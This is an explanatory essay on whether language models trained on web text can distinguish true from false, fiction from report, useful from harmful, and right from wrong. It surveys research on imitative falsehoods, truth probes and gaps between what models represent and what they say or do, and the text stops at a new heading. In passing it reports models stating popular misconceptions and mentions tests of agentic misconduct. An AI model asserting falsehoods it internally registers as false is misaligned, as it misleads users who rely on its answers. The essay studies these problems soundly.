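# Can a machine learn what is true, real, useful and right from unfiltered text, and what grounds these distinctions?

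## What is the question, and what does a language model learn from?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To build one, developers train a neural network to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web. The web includes physics lectures, horoscopes, court records, novels, and advice both for and against vaccination. Hardly any of it is labeled as accurate, invented, safe to follow or decent. Yet people ask the finished systems to check facts, explain symptoms and talk through moral decisions. That makes sense only if the model has learned during training to distinguish true statements from false ones, reports from stories, good advice from bad, and right from wrong. There is a good deal of evidence on how much of this a model can learn from text alone and how much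 must come from somewhere else, but the question is still open.

### Predicting the next token

Training starts by splitting text into tokens, which Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes as short chunks, often only a few characters long, such as common words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words. The books used to train GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, contained 985 million words, or 1.3 billion tokens, according to Columbia University's lecture notes *Pretraining*.

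The network receives the beginning of a document and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly, so that this token would have had a higher probability. Then it moves on and does the same again, across the whole corpus. The number that training reduces is the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

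$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is the average surprise at the actual next token, in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it has base 2. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats; a token at one in a hundred adds 4.6. For a sense of scale, *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained a small model, the size of the early GPT-2, on web text and reached a loss of 2.99. That is about the uncertainty of a choice among twenty equally likely tokens.

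The formula is the whole objective. It takes account of which token came next, but not whether the sentence was true, the advice sound or the conduct decent. Suppose 60 of every 100 documents containing a certain opening phrase continue with a popular error and 40 with the correct figure, and nothing earlier in the documents separates the two groups. A model achieves the lowest average loss, 0.67 nats, by giving the error a probability of 60%. A model that gave the error 1% and the correct figure 99% would average 2.77 nats, and training would push it back towards the error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain that pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its text, and that any large corpus contains "errors and half-truths". They also show that a model fitted well to entirely true text will still generate some falsehoods, because facts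 like birthdays follow no pattern from which it could work out the ones it has not seen.

Low loss doesn't mean that a text is useful either. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web pages, ran four language models on the documents that each cleaning step had removed. The models best predicted the documents removed for being repetitive, since repeated patterns make the next words easier to predict.

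Prediction can still teach a model more than the surface of language. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and some account of what each character wants and knows to continue a story. A model can gain such knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text, but it is unclear whether it learns the difference between true and false, or right and wrong, in the same way.

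### From base model to assistant

The stage just described is pretraining, the first and by far the largest part of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full record of it, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model together with its data. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times the size of GPT-1's book collection, and then trained on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the larger version, these stages and an extension to longer documents took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

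This training produces a base model, which continues any document with more of the same kind of text. If a document opens like a conspiracy newsletter, more conspiracy theories are a good continuation as measured by the training loss. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main techniques. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a program's test suite or a comparison with the known answer to an arithmetic problem.

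Post-training is the first stage in which someone grades the model's output for something other than likelihood. According to Anthropic, human reviewers score its models' responses on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. So when a finished assistant corrects a false claim, it could have learned to do so in either pretraining or post-training, and only testing the base model can show which. Marks and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many personas, or types of speaker, during pretraining, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them. On that view, much of the raw material for honesty or good judgement was already in the web text. They are unsure how complete this account is.

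### What "unfiltered" means

The word "unfiltered" covers a wide range of text, with a raw crawl at one end. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used a version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that contains 240 trillion tokens from before 2023. That version had little processing beyond extracting the text from the pages' code.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on a lightly cleaned collection of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, leaving out those from a blocklist of offensive forums. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues later examined this collection in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). An automatic classifier marked 4.3% of the documents as toxic. Among the documents they could trace to a news site with a reliability rating, at least 12% came from sites of low or mixed reliability, and at least 63,000 documents had circulated on forums that Reddit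 banned or restricted. The last two figures are minimums because OpenAI's collection had no source records, and the researchers could trace only the part that overlapped with a public replica.

Current developers filter more. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious sites, keeps only English and Chinese text, uses a language model to find prohibited content, and strips out advertisements and navigation bars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats filtering for harmful and duplicate material as ordinary practice, so no leading model today learns from strictly unfiltered text. Steps like these catch spam, repetition and dangerous or offensive material, but they don't sort text by whether it is true, so a fluent, polite paragraph that is wrong about the brain would pass all of them.

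### One sentence in five documents

Suppose a web crawl picks up the false claim *Humans use only ten per cent of their brains*, word for word, in five places.

| Where the sentence stands | What the writer is doing with it | What gives this away |
|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia's list of common myths | Recording it as an error | The heading at the top of the list |
| A post on a self-improvement forum | Asserting it in earnest | The poster goes on to recommend a memory course |
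| A novel | Putting it in the mouth of a quack doctor | The title page, the quotation marks, and earlier chapters about the doctor |
| A satirical news article | Having an invented minister use it to defend a budget | The name of the site and the absurdity of the rest |
| A debunking | Quoting it in order to refute it | The next paragraph, about scans that show activity throughout the brain |

The nine words are the same in all five documents, so a model that has reached "ten per cent of their" lowers its loss by predicting "brains" in every one, including the debunking. The text before and after the sentence differs. A forum post of this sort continues with enthusiasm and a debunking continues with evidence, so a model that tracks the kind of document will predict the following lines better.

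Some of the cues never reach the model, though. Software that removes menus and boilerplate from a page may well remove the satirical site's name too. *Nothing from Something* gave its model text in blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model didn't receive a heading or title page further back than that. Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 tokens at once, around half of a 100,000-word novel. Only two of the five documents, the list and the debunking, contain any indication that the claim is false. For the other three, that information has to come from other documents.

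### Four distinctions

The five documents also show that "telling truth from falsehood" is too coarse a description of the problem, because whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether its writer is writing fiction. The forum post is false without being fiction, and the novel may correctly say that London lies on the Thames. A model that sorted text perfectly into stories and reports would still have to find the errors in the reports.

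Whether a text is useful or harmful depends on what happens when somebody acts on it, and therefore on who that person is and what they want. Accuracy doesn't guarantee that a text is useful or harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and such instructions are dangerous because they are correct. Conversely, a teacher who tells a class of ten-year-olds that the planets move in circles is saying something false, but it serves them well enough.

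Right and wrong apply to conduct, and people disagree about the standard itself. Someone may know every fact about a promise to a dying friend and still not know whether it is permissible to break it. Similarly, a model can learn which acts people condemn, but that doesn't settle which acts are wrong. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith list ethical conduct (including honesty) and helpfulness as separate aims and rank them in case they conflict. The ranking would have little use if achieving one aim also achieved the other.

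The four also differ in what could correct a mistake. A program can check a sum, and a library catalogue shows which books are novels. It may take years to find out whether advice was useful, and there is no agreed way to check moral claims. A model's high score on questions about capital cities is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges what is real, useful or right.

### Representing a difference, stating it and acting on it

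"The model can tell them apart" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model's internal processing reflects the difference, that the model answers correctly when asked about it, or that the model's behavior depends on it. In practice, one of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often reported as evidence for another.

Researchers look for a difference inside a model by examining its activations, the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They run the model on, say, several hundred statements known to be true or false, record the activations at some layer, and use them to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also correctly sorts statements it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the difference, or about something correlated with it.

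There is some evidence for that last possibility. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 400 short patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous. The model's written answers flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A probe on its activations, given one hazardous and one harmless case, scored the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between internal knowledge and output, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from a ranking score, which are different quantities. Their cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would therefore score about 83% on the ranking measure, counting ties as half. Some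 gap between the activations and the answers probably remains, but it is smaller than the reported figure suggests.

Other work finds the same kind of gap without any probe. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured models' grammatical knowledge in two ways, from the probabilities they gave to text and by asking them in chat. In the best-resourced languages, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.473 lower in chat on a scale from 0 to 1, while the largest scored 0.070 lower. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case with factual questions, in which a model's internal scores identified an answer perfectly but the model was unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts.

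A correct answer can mislead in the opposite way, because it may depend on how the question is worded. So "model belief" is best kept for cases where a model answers as if a claim were true across many differently worded questions, and the term implies nothing about consciousness.

A model can judge correctly and still not act on its judgment. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models that can call on outside tools do so when a task requires it. In one large model, cases where it correctly judged that it needed a tool but failed to use one were 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse. In a version of the same model that writes out its reasoning first, the difference was 1.96 points. Reasoning does not always narrow the gap this much. In the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models chose worse moves than their own estimates warranted,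 even after stating those estimates. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that, in a simple grid world, editing a model's written reasoning strongly redirected its choices, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisively it would act had much less effect.

What a model says and how it acts can also improve together. Anthropic reports that training a model on a small set of chats in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced its rate of misconduct to zero in tests where it had to act with tools, even though the chats involved no tools.

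*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers three possible explanations for a gap between what models know about other people's beliefs and what they do. A model may lack the capacity to represent those beliefs, it may have the capacity but use it only when a question looks like a familiar test, or it may represent the beliefs without any connection to its choice of action. A missing capacity calls for better training data, and an unused one may need only a better prompt. If the connection to action is missing, neither more text nor a more accurate probe will supply it.

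## Why would predicting text favour truth over falsehood?

The training loss doesn't measure truth, so if a model gives true statements more probability than false ones, some regularity in the text must make the true ones easier to predict.

The most natural explanation is that a great deal of text describes the same world. A tide table, a ship's log and a fisherman's diary have different authors, but they all describe tides caused by the same moon, so a network that has learned how tides work can predict all three better. That knowledge doesn't help it predict invented tide times, which it would have to memorize one by one.

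Mistakes also tend to differ from one another. Everyone who correctly multiplies 17 by 24 writes 408, while people who make a mistake write 398, 418, 308 or something else. The right answer can therefore be the most common one even if most people get it wrong.

But many errors are widely shared. Nearly everyone who is wrong about how much of the brain humans use writes the same figure, ten percent. Astrologers agree about the temperament of Libras, and a conspiracy theory may be more consistent than the news reports its believers reject. Falsehoods like these can be as predictable as truths, and the training objective rewards a model for reproducing them. So whether predicting text favours truth depends on how falsehoods are distributed in the text.

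### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. It contrasts this with an ordinary failure to learn, as when GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and answered 14812, about a tenth of the correct product. A larger model that fits its training text better should make fewer mistakes from failing to learn, but produce more imitative falsehoods.

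To test this, they wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested their early questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. Human graders counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" counted as true. They graded separately whether each answer was informative. The model sizes below are numbers of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.

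| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The larger models were less truthful, but the last column shows that they gave at least as many useful true answers. Mostly, they gave false answers where the smaller models gave uninformative ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that mirrors are made of glass, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. With a prompt that encouraged careful answers, the largest model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

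Part of the decline comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions, since they kept the ones that the largest model got wrong. But on the 380 questions they hadn't tried out, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.258 for the third, then rose slightly to 0.284 for the largest. The share of true answers also fell, from 43.6% to 26.8%, in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that played no part in the selection. When the researchers turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, larger models did better. This is good evidence that the models were reproducing misconceptions, not just failing because of odd phrasing.

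A later version of the paper shows the downward trend reversing among the largest models from several developers, although most of the gains came with extra prompting, fine-tuning or better-filtered text. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found a similar reversal on six of eleven other tasks where larger models had been doing worse. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) reported that larger models no longer score lower, even among base models. It also found that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training seems to supply much of the truthfulness that users see.

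Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, truthfulness scores fell with size among the small models and rose with size among the larger ones. The turning point varied from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and some families trained on carefully selected text had no decline. These turning points are rough estimates. For Pythia, the best-studied family, the estimate is 3.5 billion, but the interval is 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and its upper end is larger than any Pythia model. Amin also cannot separate the effect of better text from the effects of other changes in training.

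A model can also pick out many of the test's true answers without seeing the questions. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The test's creators replaced it with a two-choice version, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of the true answers in that version open with a negation such as "No", against 6% of the false ones. A classifier that used six such features of style, and never saw a question, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time. Removing the answer pairs with the strongest cues left the ranking of 14 open models largely unchanged, so the cues probably don't explain most of the difference between models. But they make it harder to tell how much of a rising score comes from knowledge and how much from skill at recognizing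 what a careful answer looks like.

### Inferring the kind of author

A model may come to favor true statements partly by recognizing careful writing. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) observe that no writer on the web is right about everything, so a model has to connect writers who are accurate about different subjects to learn a general notion of truth. They suggest that it groups these writers into a truthful persona through shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that infers this persona from the start of a document can then predict accurate statements from that writer on a new subject.

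The researchers tested the idea in an invented arithmetic. Each operator had two possible meanings, for instance addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. Every line of training text named an agent and gave an equation. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful agents at most 20%. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on these lines. Three agents used all four operators, while four others used only the first three, so the network had to predict how those four agents would use the last operator.

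In one version, two of the three fully observed agents were truthful throughout and the third was untruthful throughout. The network extended this pattern to the new operator, predicting true answers for an agent who had been truthful on the other three and false answers for one who had been untruthful. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about a different pair of operators. The network's predictions then lost their clear pattern, and it even predicted false answers for the most truthful of the four, because the agent most similar to that one was wrong about the last operator. The network had seen true answers for every operator in both versions, but only the first version connected those answers through agents who were truthful about every operator.

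Joshi and colleagues also found that, just before the network wrote an answer, its activations carried both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was speaking. The network seems to compute both and select one according to the speaker. If large models do the same, making a model more truthful mainly requires changing which answer it selects, and a few examples might be enough to do that.

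Their experiment with Alpaca, an early chat model, supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, as judged by an automatic grader. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not improve it. Some of the gain could be due to style, because true answers in this benchmark often begin with "No". On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers clearly lowered it, to 30.7%.

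The persona account explains how a model could learn to separate two groups of writers, but not how it could learn which group is right. In the arithmetic experiment, a random draw decided which meaning was true, and the network would have learned the same two groups if the draw had gone the other way. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features define the truthful persona in real text, or whether those features only correlate with accuracy.

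### What one claim reveals about the next

A model might not need clues from style to distinguish true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

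They built a very small world in which this is the only clue. Each training example has four tokens: a subject $x$, its attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and its attribute $y'$. An example might read "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". A hidden bit $T$ is 1 with probability $\rho$, in which case both attributes are correct. Otherwise $T$ is 0, and the generator draws both attributes at random from a long list.

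Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and the model has reached the last token. If it ignores $T$, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of 0.8 and spread the remaining 0.2 over the list. That costs 0.32 bits when the example is true. When it is false, it costs 2.32 bits more than the unavoidable cost of guessing from the list. A model that knows $T$ avoids both costs. It is certain of the answer in true examples and spreads its probability evenly in false ones. The average saving is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. For a very long list, the general formula is the binary entropy of $\rho$:

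$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true. The text never states $T$, but a model that has memorized the capital of France can infer $T$ by checking the first pair.

Training goes through two phases. With 512 subjects and $\rho$ at 0.99, a one-layer network memorized the correct attributes in fewer than 1,000 batches of examples. At that point, it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first pair. A truth direction, meaning a direction in activation space along which true and false examples separate, appeared only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident after a false pair. Raising $\rho$ delayed this second phase, as one would expect if a smaller reduction in loss gives a weaker training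 signal.

The mechanism depends on layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each list of activations to a fixed length. In a simplified version of the network, the subject "France" adds its memorized attribute, Paris, and subtracts France. The attribute "Paris" adds the subject it belongs to, France, and subtracts Paris. After a true pair, these four contributions largely cancel. After "France, Rome", the sum is Paris minus France plus Italy minus Rome. Nothing cancels, so the list of activations has a greater geometric length. The memorized answer to the second question, British, is present in both cases. After a true pair, the list contains little else, so normalization enlarges the answer and the prediction becomes sharper. After a false pair, the uncancelled terms take up much of the fixed length, and the prediction is flatter. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization,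 no straight boundary separates true from false in this simplified network.

The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small, more conventional networks on pairs of simple English facts. They also gave Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, factual sentences to complete. The model assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Large models evidently use the accuracy of earlier statements, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the models learned to do so by the same mechanism.

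In this small world, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject. If most of the text gave Rome as the capital of France, Rome would count as true. Real falsehoods may also cluster far less. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. They found that 2.09% of events were certainly false, and that both events were false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice what chance would give.

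A calculation they don't make shows how little this helps with prediction. From their rates, exactly one of two events is false with probability 0.0200 in each order, and both are true with probability 0.9591. The most that knowing the truth of one event can save in predicting the other is their mutual information:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} \approx 0.0003 \text{ bits}$$

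If false events were equally frequent but always occurred together, as in the four-token world, the saving would be $H_2(0.0209)$, or about 0.15 bits, some five hundred times as much. The news corpus is an imperfect test, though, because "certainly false" in this kind of annotation means that the text presents an event as not having happened, so an accurate report that denies a rumor counts as containing a falsehood. News articles also probably differ from one another much less than web sources such as an encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum do. The strength of this argument depends on how strongly false assertions cluster across a real pretraining corpus, which nobody has measured.

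### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The false attributes in the four-token world are random by design. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked what happens when falsehoods are consistent instead. Each corpus in the main experiment contains 5,000 mathematical problems, and each problem appears twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. Frequency therefore gives the correct answer no advantage. In one version, the wrong solution contains a random error. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem form a coherent falsehood, a set of false claims that follow one consistent rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab + c$.

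The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this overstates the effect. Suppose there are 12 possible errors for a problem and the model simply matches the frequencies in its training text, without having memorized which error went with which problem. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04. The correct answer wins every comparison by a wide margin, although the model gives just as much probability to being wrong as to being right. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors the generator could have produced and calculated the correct answer's share of the total:

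$$s = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible errors. A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 0.5, however many errors are possible.

With random errors, the correct answer's share was 59.0% in a network of 86 million parameters. Comparing the correct answer only with the single error in the corpus, as is usual, gave a share of 77.6%, and the correct answer won 87.4% of these comparisons. Both of these figures exaggerate the advantage over chance three- to fourfold. Smaller networks showed no preference for the correct answer on this corpus, though a small preference may be hidden because the smallest networks assign a lot of probability to answers that never occurred in training. On a second corpus, with a different generator, the preference appeared in networks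 of 12 million parameters or more, and the correct answer's share reached 59.4% at 86 million.

The networks showed no preference for the correct answer when the false answers followed a coherent rule. The correct answer's share ran from 43.5% in the smallest network to 48.8% in the largest, and roughly half of the shortfall below 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared answers of equal length. The preference for truth seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the problem. A further experiment varied this directly. The wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, and a visible digit in the problem determined which offset. The table gives the correct answer's share on new problems.

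| Errors in the training text | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Chosen by a pattern the model never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one visible digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |

A learnable pattern of error thus pushed the correct answer below half. Compared with only the error that fit the pattern, however, the correct answer still held 65.1% at 474 million parameters, so the drop doesn't show that the wrong answer became more likely than the correct one. The rest of the shortfall came from probability on other errors, and the model's arithmetic may simply have become less certain. The random and learnable versions also used different problems, which may not have been equally hard.

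Krestnikov first proposed that compression explains the preference. A model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly, and a false rule that needs few bits should be easier to accommodate than thousands of unrelated errors. But two experiments designed to confirm this did not. Using two false rules at random instead of one raised the correct answer's wins in paired comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at about 48%. Making a single false rule longer, by giving it more constants to store, should have made it harder to accommodate, but the correct answer's share didn't rise. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim and keeps compression only as a possible interpretation. The simplest rule in the second experiment, which corrupted only the first multiplication of each solution, is also an exception to the main result. The correct answer had a 55.6% share against it at 86 million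 parameters, and why this rule behaved differently is unknown.

Scattering the errors helps a model's users more than the share suggests, because scattered errors split the probability among themselves and leave the correct answer as the most probable one. When the 86-million-parameter networks wrote out their most probable solution, those trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time, and those trained with a coherent rule were right 35.5% of the time. When random errors outnumbered correct answers four to one, correct answers still held a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% that matching the text would give. With a coherent rule, the models favored the more frequent system. They favored the false system in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the text, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

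This fits the history of TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions that many people share and state in the same way. It is less clear how far the result extends to large models trained on the web. Krestnikov's false rules conflict with little else in the corpus, whereas the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains conflicts with what neurologists write about strokes and what anesthetists write about sedation. The closest test on natural text replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every France became Japan and every Paris became Tokyo. Models trained on equal parts of the original and altered text didn't favor the originals. But a consistent swap preserves most of the relations between the names, so it creates few conflicts. Adding a chain of verification steps to the mathematical problems did make the correct answer win more often against a coherent rule,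 though Krestnikov didn't measure its share. If models do learn from text alone to favor the truth over a popular, consistent falsehood, the most likely reason is that the falsehood conflicts with other text, but experiments have barely tested this so far.

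## Do trained models represent the difference between true and false?

Large language models carry information in their activations about whether simple factual statements are true. Researchers have shown this in several families of models by training probes, which are classifiers that take activations as input, and a probe trained on one topic sometimes works on others. They disagree about what the probes detect. *Paris is in France* is true, but it also sounds right, people often write it, and almost any speaker would say it. A probe trained on sentences like this could be using any of those properties. Truth differs from the others only on harder material, such as popular misconceptions, where a truth detector would be most useful.

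*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that a model asked whether a statement is true can base its answer on anything the prompt contains or leaves out. Clever prompting alone can't separate what the model has learned about the world from its reaction to the question.

### How to build and test a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. They wrote short statements from fixed templates, including 1,496 about which country a city is in, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words and several thousand about which of two numbers is larger. They chose facts the models were very likely to have learned, so that gaps in their training wouldn't confuse the results. They ran the statements through Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

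To find out where in the network to look, Marks and Tegmark gave a model two solved examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, which it had to label as true or false. They ran the same text again with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time. If the copied activations shift the answer from "false" towards "true", they contain something the model uses to answer. Copying had this effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its period) and just before the answer. The activations at the name probably just encode the city, and those just before the answer encode the answer itself. Marks and Tegmark therefore took their activations from the end of the statement, where the model could have combined the city and the country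 to work out whether the statement is true.

Their simplest probe subtracts the average activations of the false statements from the average activations of the true ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of thousands, and they averaged (4, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the truth direction $\theta$, (3, −1). A new statement with activations (3, 1) scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8. The average true statement scores 11 and the average false one scores 1. Since 8 is above the midpoint of 6, the probe classifies the new statement as true. Logistic regression, the more common method, fits the boundary that best separates the training statements. The direction it finds can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid another feature that overlaps with it. Marks and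 Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate.

A probe that works on new statements about cities might only have learned something about cities, so the researchers also tested it on other topics and sentence structures. The results depended on the model's size. In the smallest model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a probe relying on one pattern would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false separated in the same direction for both kinds of statement.

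As a last test, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations along the truth direction while the model processed a statement, and could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The directions from the simple subtraction had more effect than those from logistic regression. Changing how the model treats statements is stronger evidence than probe accuracy alone, because a probe can detect information in the activations that the model never uses.

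### Truth or likely wording

A model is trained to estimate how likely text is, so a probe might be detecting likelihood rather than truth. Truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest Llama 2 model gave to the text for the plain statements about cities, and 0.95 for the Spanish words. A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore have seemed excellent at detecting truth on either set.

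Adding "not" to a statement can make its most probable ending false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns France the highest probability. The correlation between truth and log probability fell to −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained some probes on plain and negated statements together. A probe that tracked only how closely Paris and France are associated would get half of these wrong. They also built a comparison set of 10,000 passages that make no factual claim and end in either a likely or an unlikely token, and trained probes on it.

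Likelihood is also a weak guide to truth on more varied material. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. In English, a random true statement received a higher likelihood than a random false one about 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In Hindi, the figure was 55.0%. Comparing each claim's likelihood given a description of factual statements with its likelihood given a description of non-factual ones raised the figures only to 77.8% in English and 58.1% in Hindi. A probe that does much better than this on varied statements is probably using more than the likelihood of the words.

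These controls don't rule out that the probe detects what people commonly assert. Negation separates truth from likely wording but not from common opinion, since nearly everyone would reject the false claim that Paris is not in France.

### What is true and what sounds true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested base models on claims whose truth and plausibility conflict. Each model was first shown obvious claims marked true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (true) or that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). It then had to mark common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The obvious examples fit both "mark what is true" and "mark what sounds true", so the model's answers on the later claims show which rule it applied.

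They repeated the test on a long series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They used Olmo 3, whose developer published its checkpoints, and Apertus, another open model. The models switched suddenly between choosing truth and choosing plausibility, instead of getting steadily better at choosing truth, and were still switching after trillions of tokens.

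Wen and colleagues found similar switches in other tests where a shallow rule competes with a better one. In one test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2 and 3, so the model could either solve the next sum or continue the sequence by writing 4. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Noise is unlikely to explain the switches. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of grading free text, and averaged the results over four random seeds. On ten ordinary datasets, performance stayed stable throughout pretraining. The switches also appeared in the difference in probability between right and wrong answers, so they aren't small changes exaggerated by a pass-or-fail score. One more training step hardly changed the answers, so the checkpoints were not on the verge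 of switching. In the test with the sums, merging five checkpoints into one reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. They steadied the behavior by selecting the training text, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

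The test measures only the model's answers, so a checkpoint that marks claims by plausibility may still represent their truth in its activations. The switches don't show that this information disappears and comes back. But the ambiguity in the examples also affects probes. If all the training statements are obvious, "true" and "sounds true" give the same labels, and high accuracy on other obvious statements can't show which one the probe has learned. Every test of a truth probe should therefore include surprising truths and misconceptions.

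### Claims the model knows nothing about

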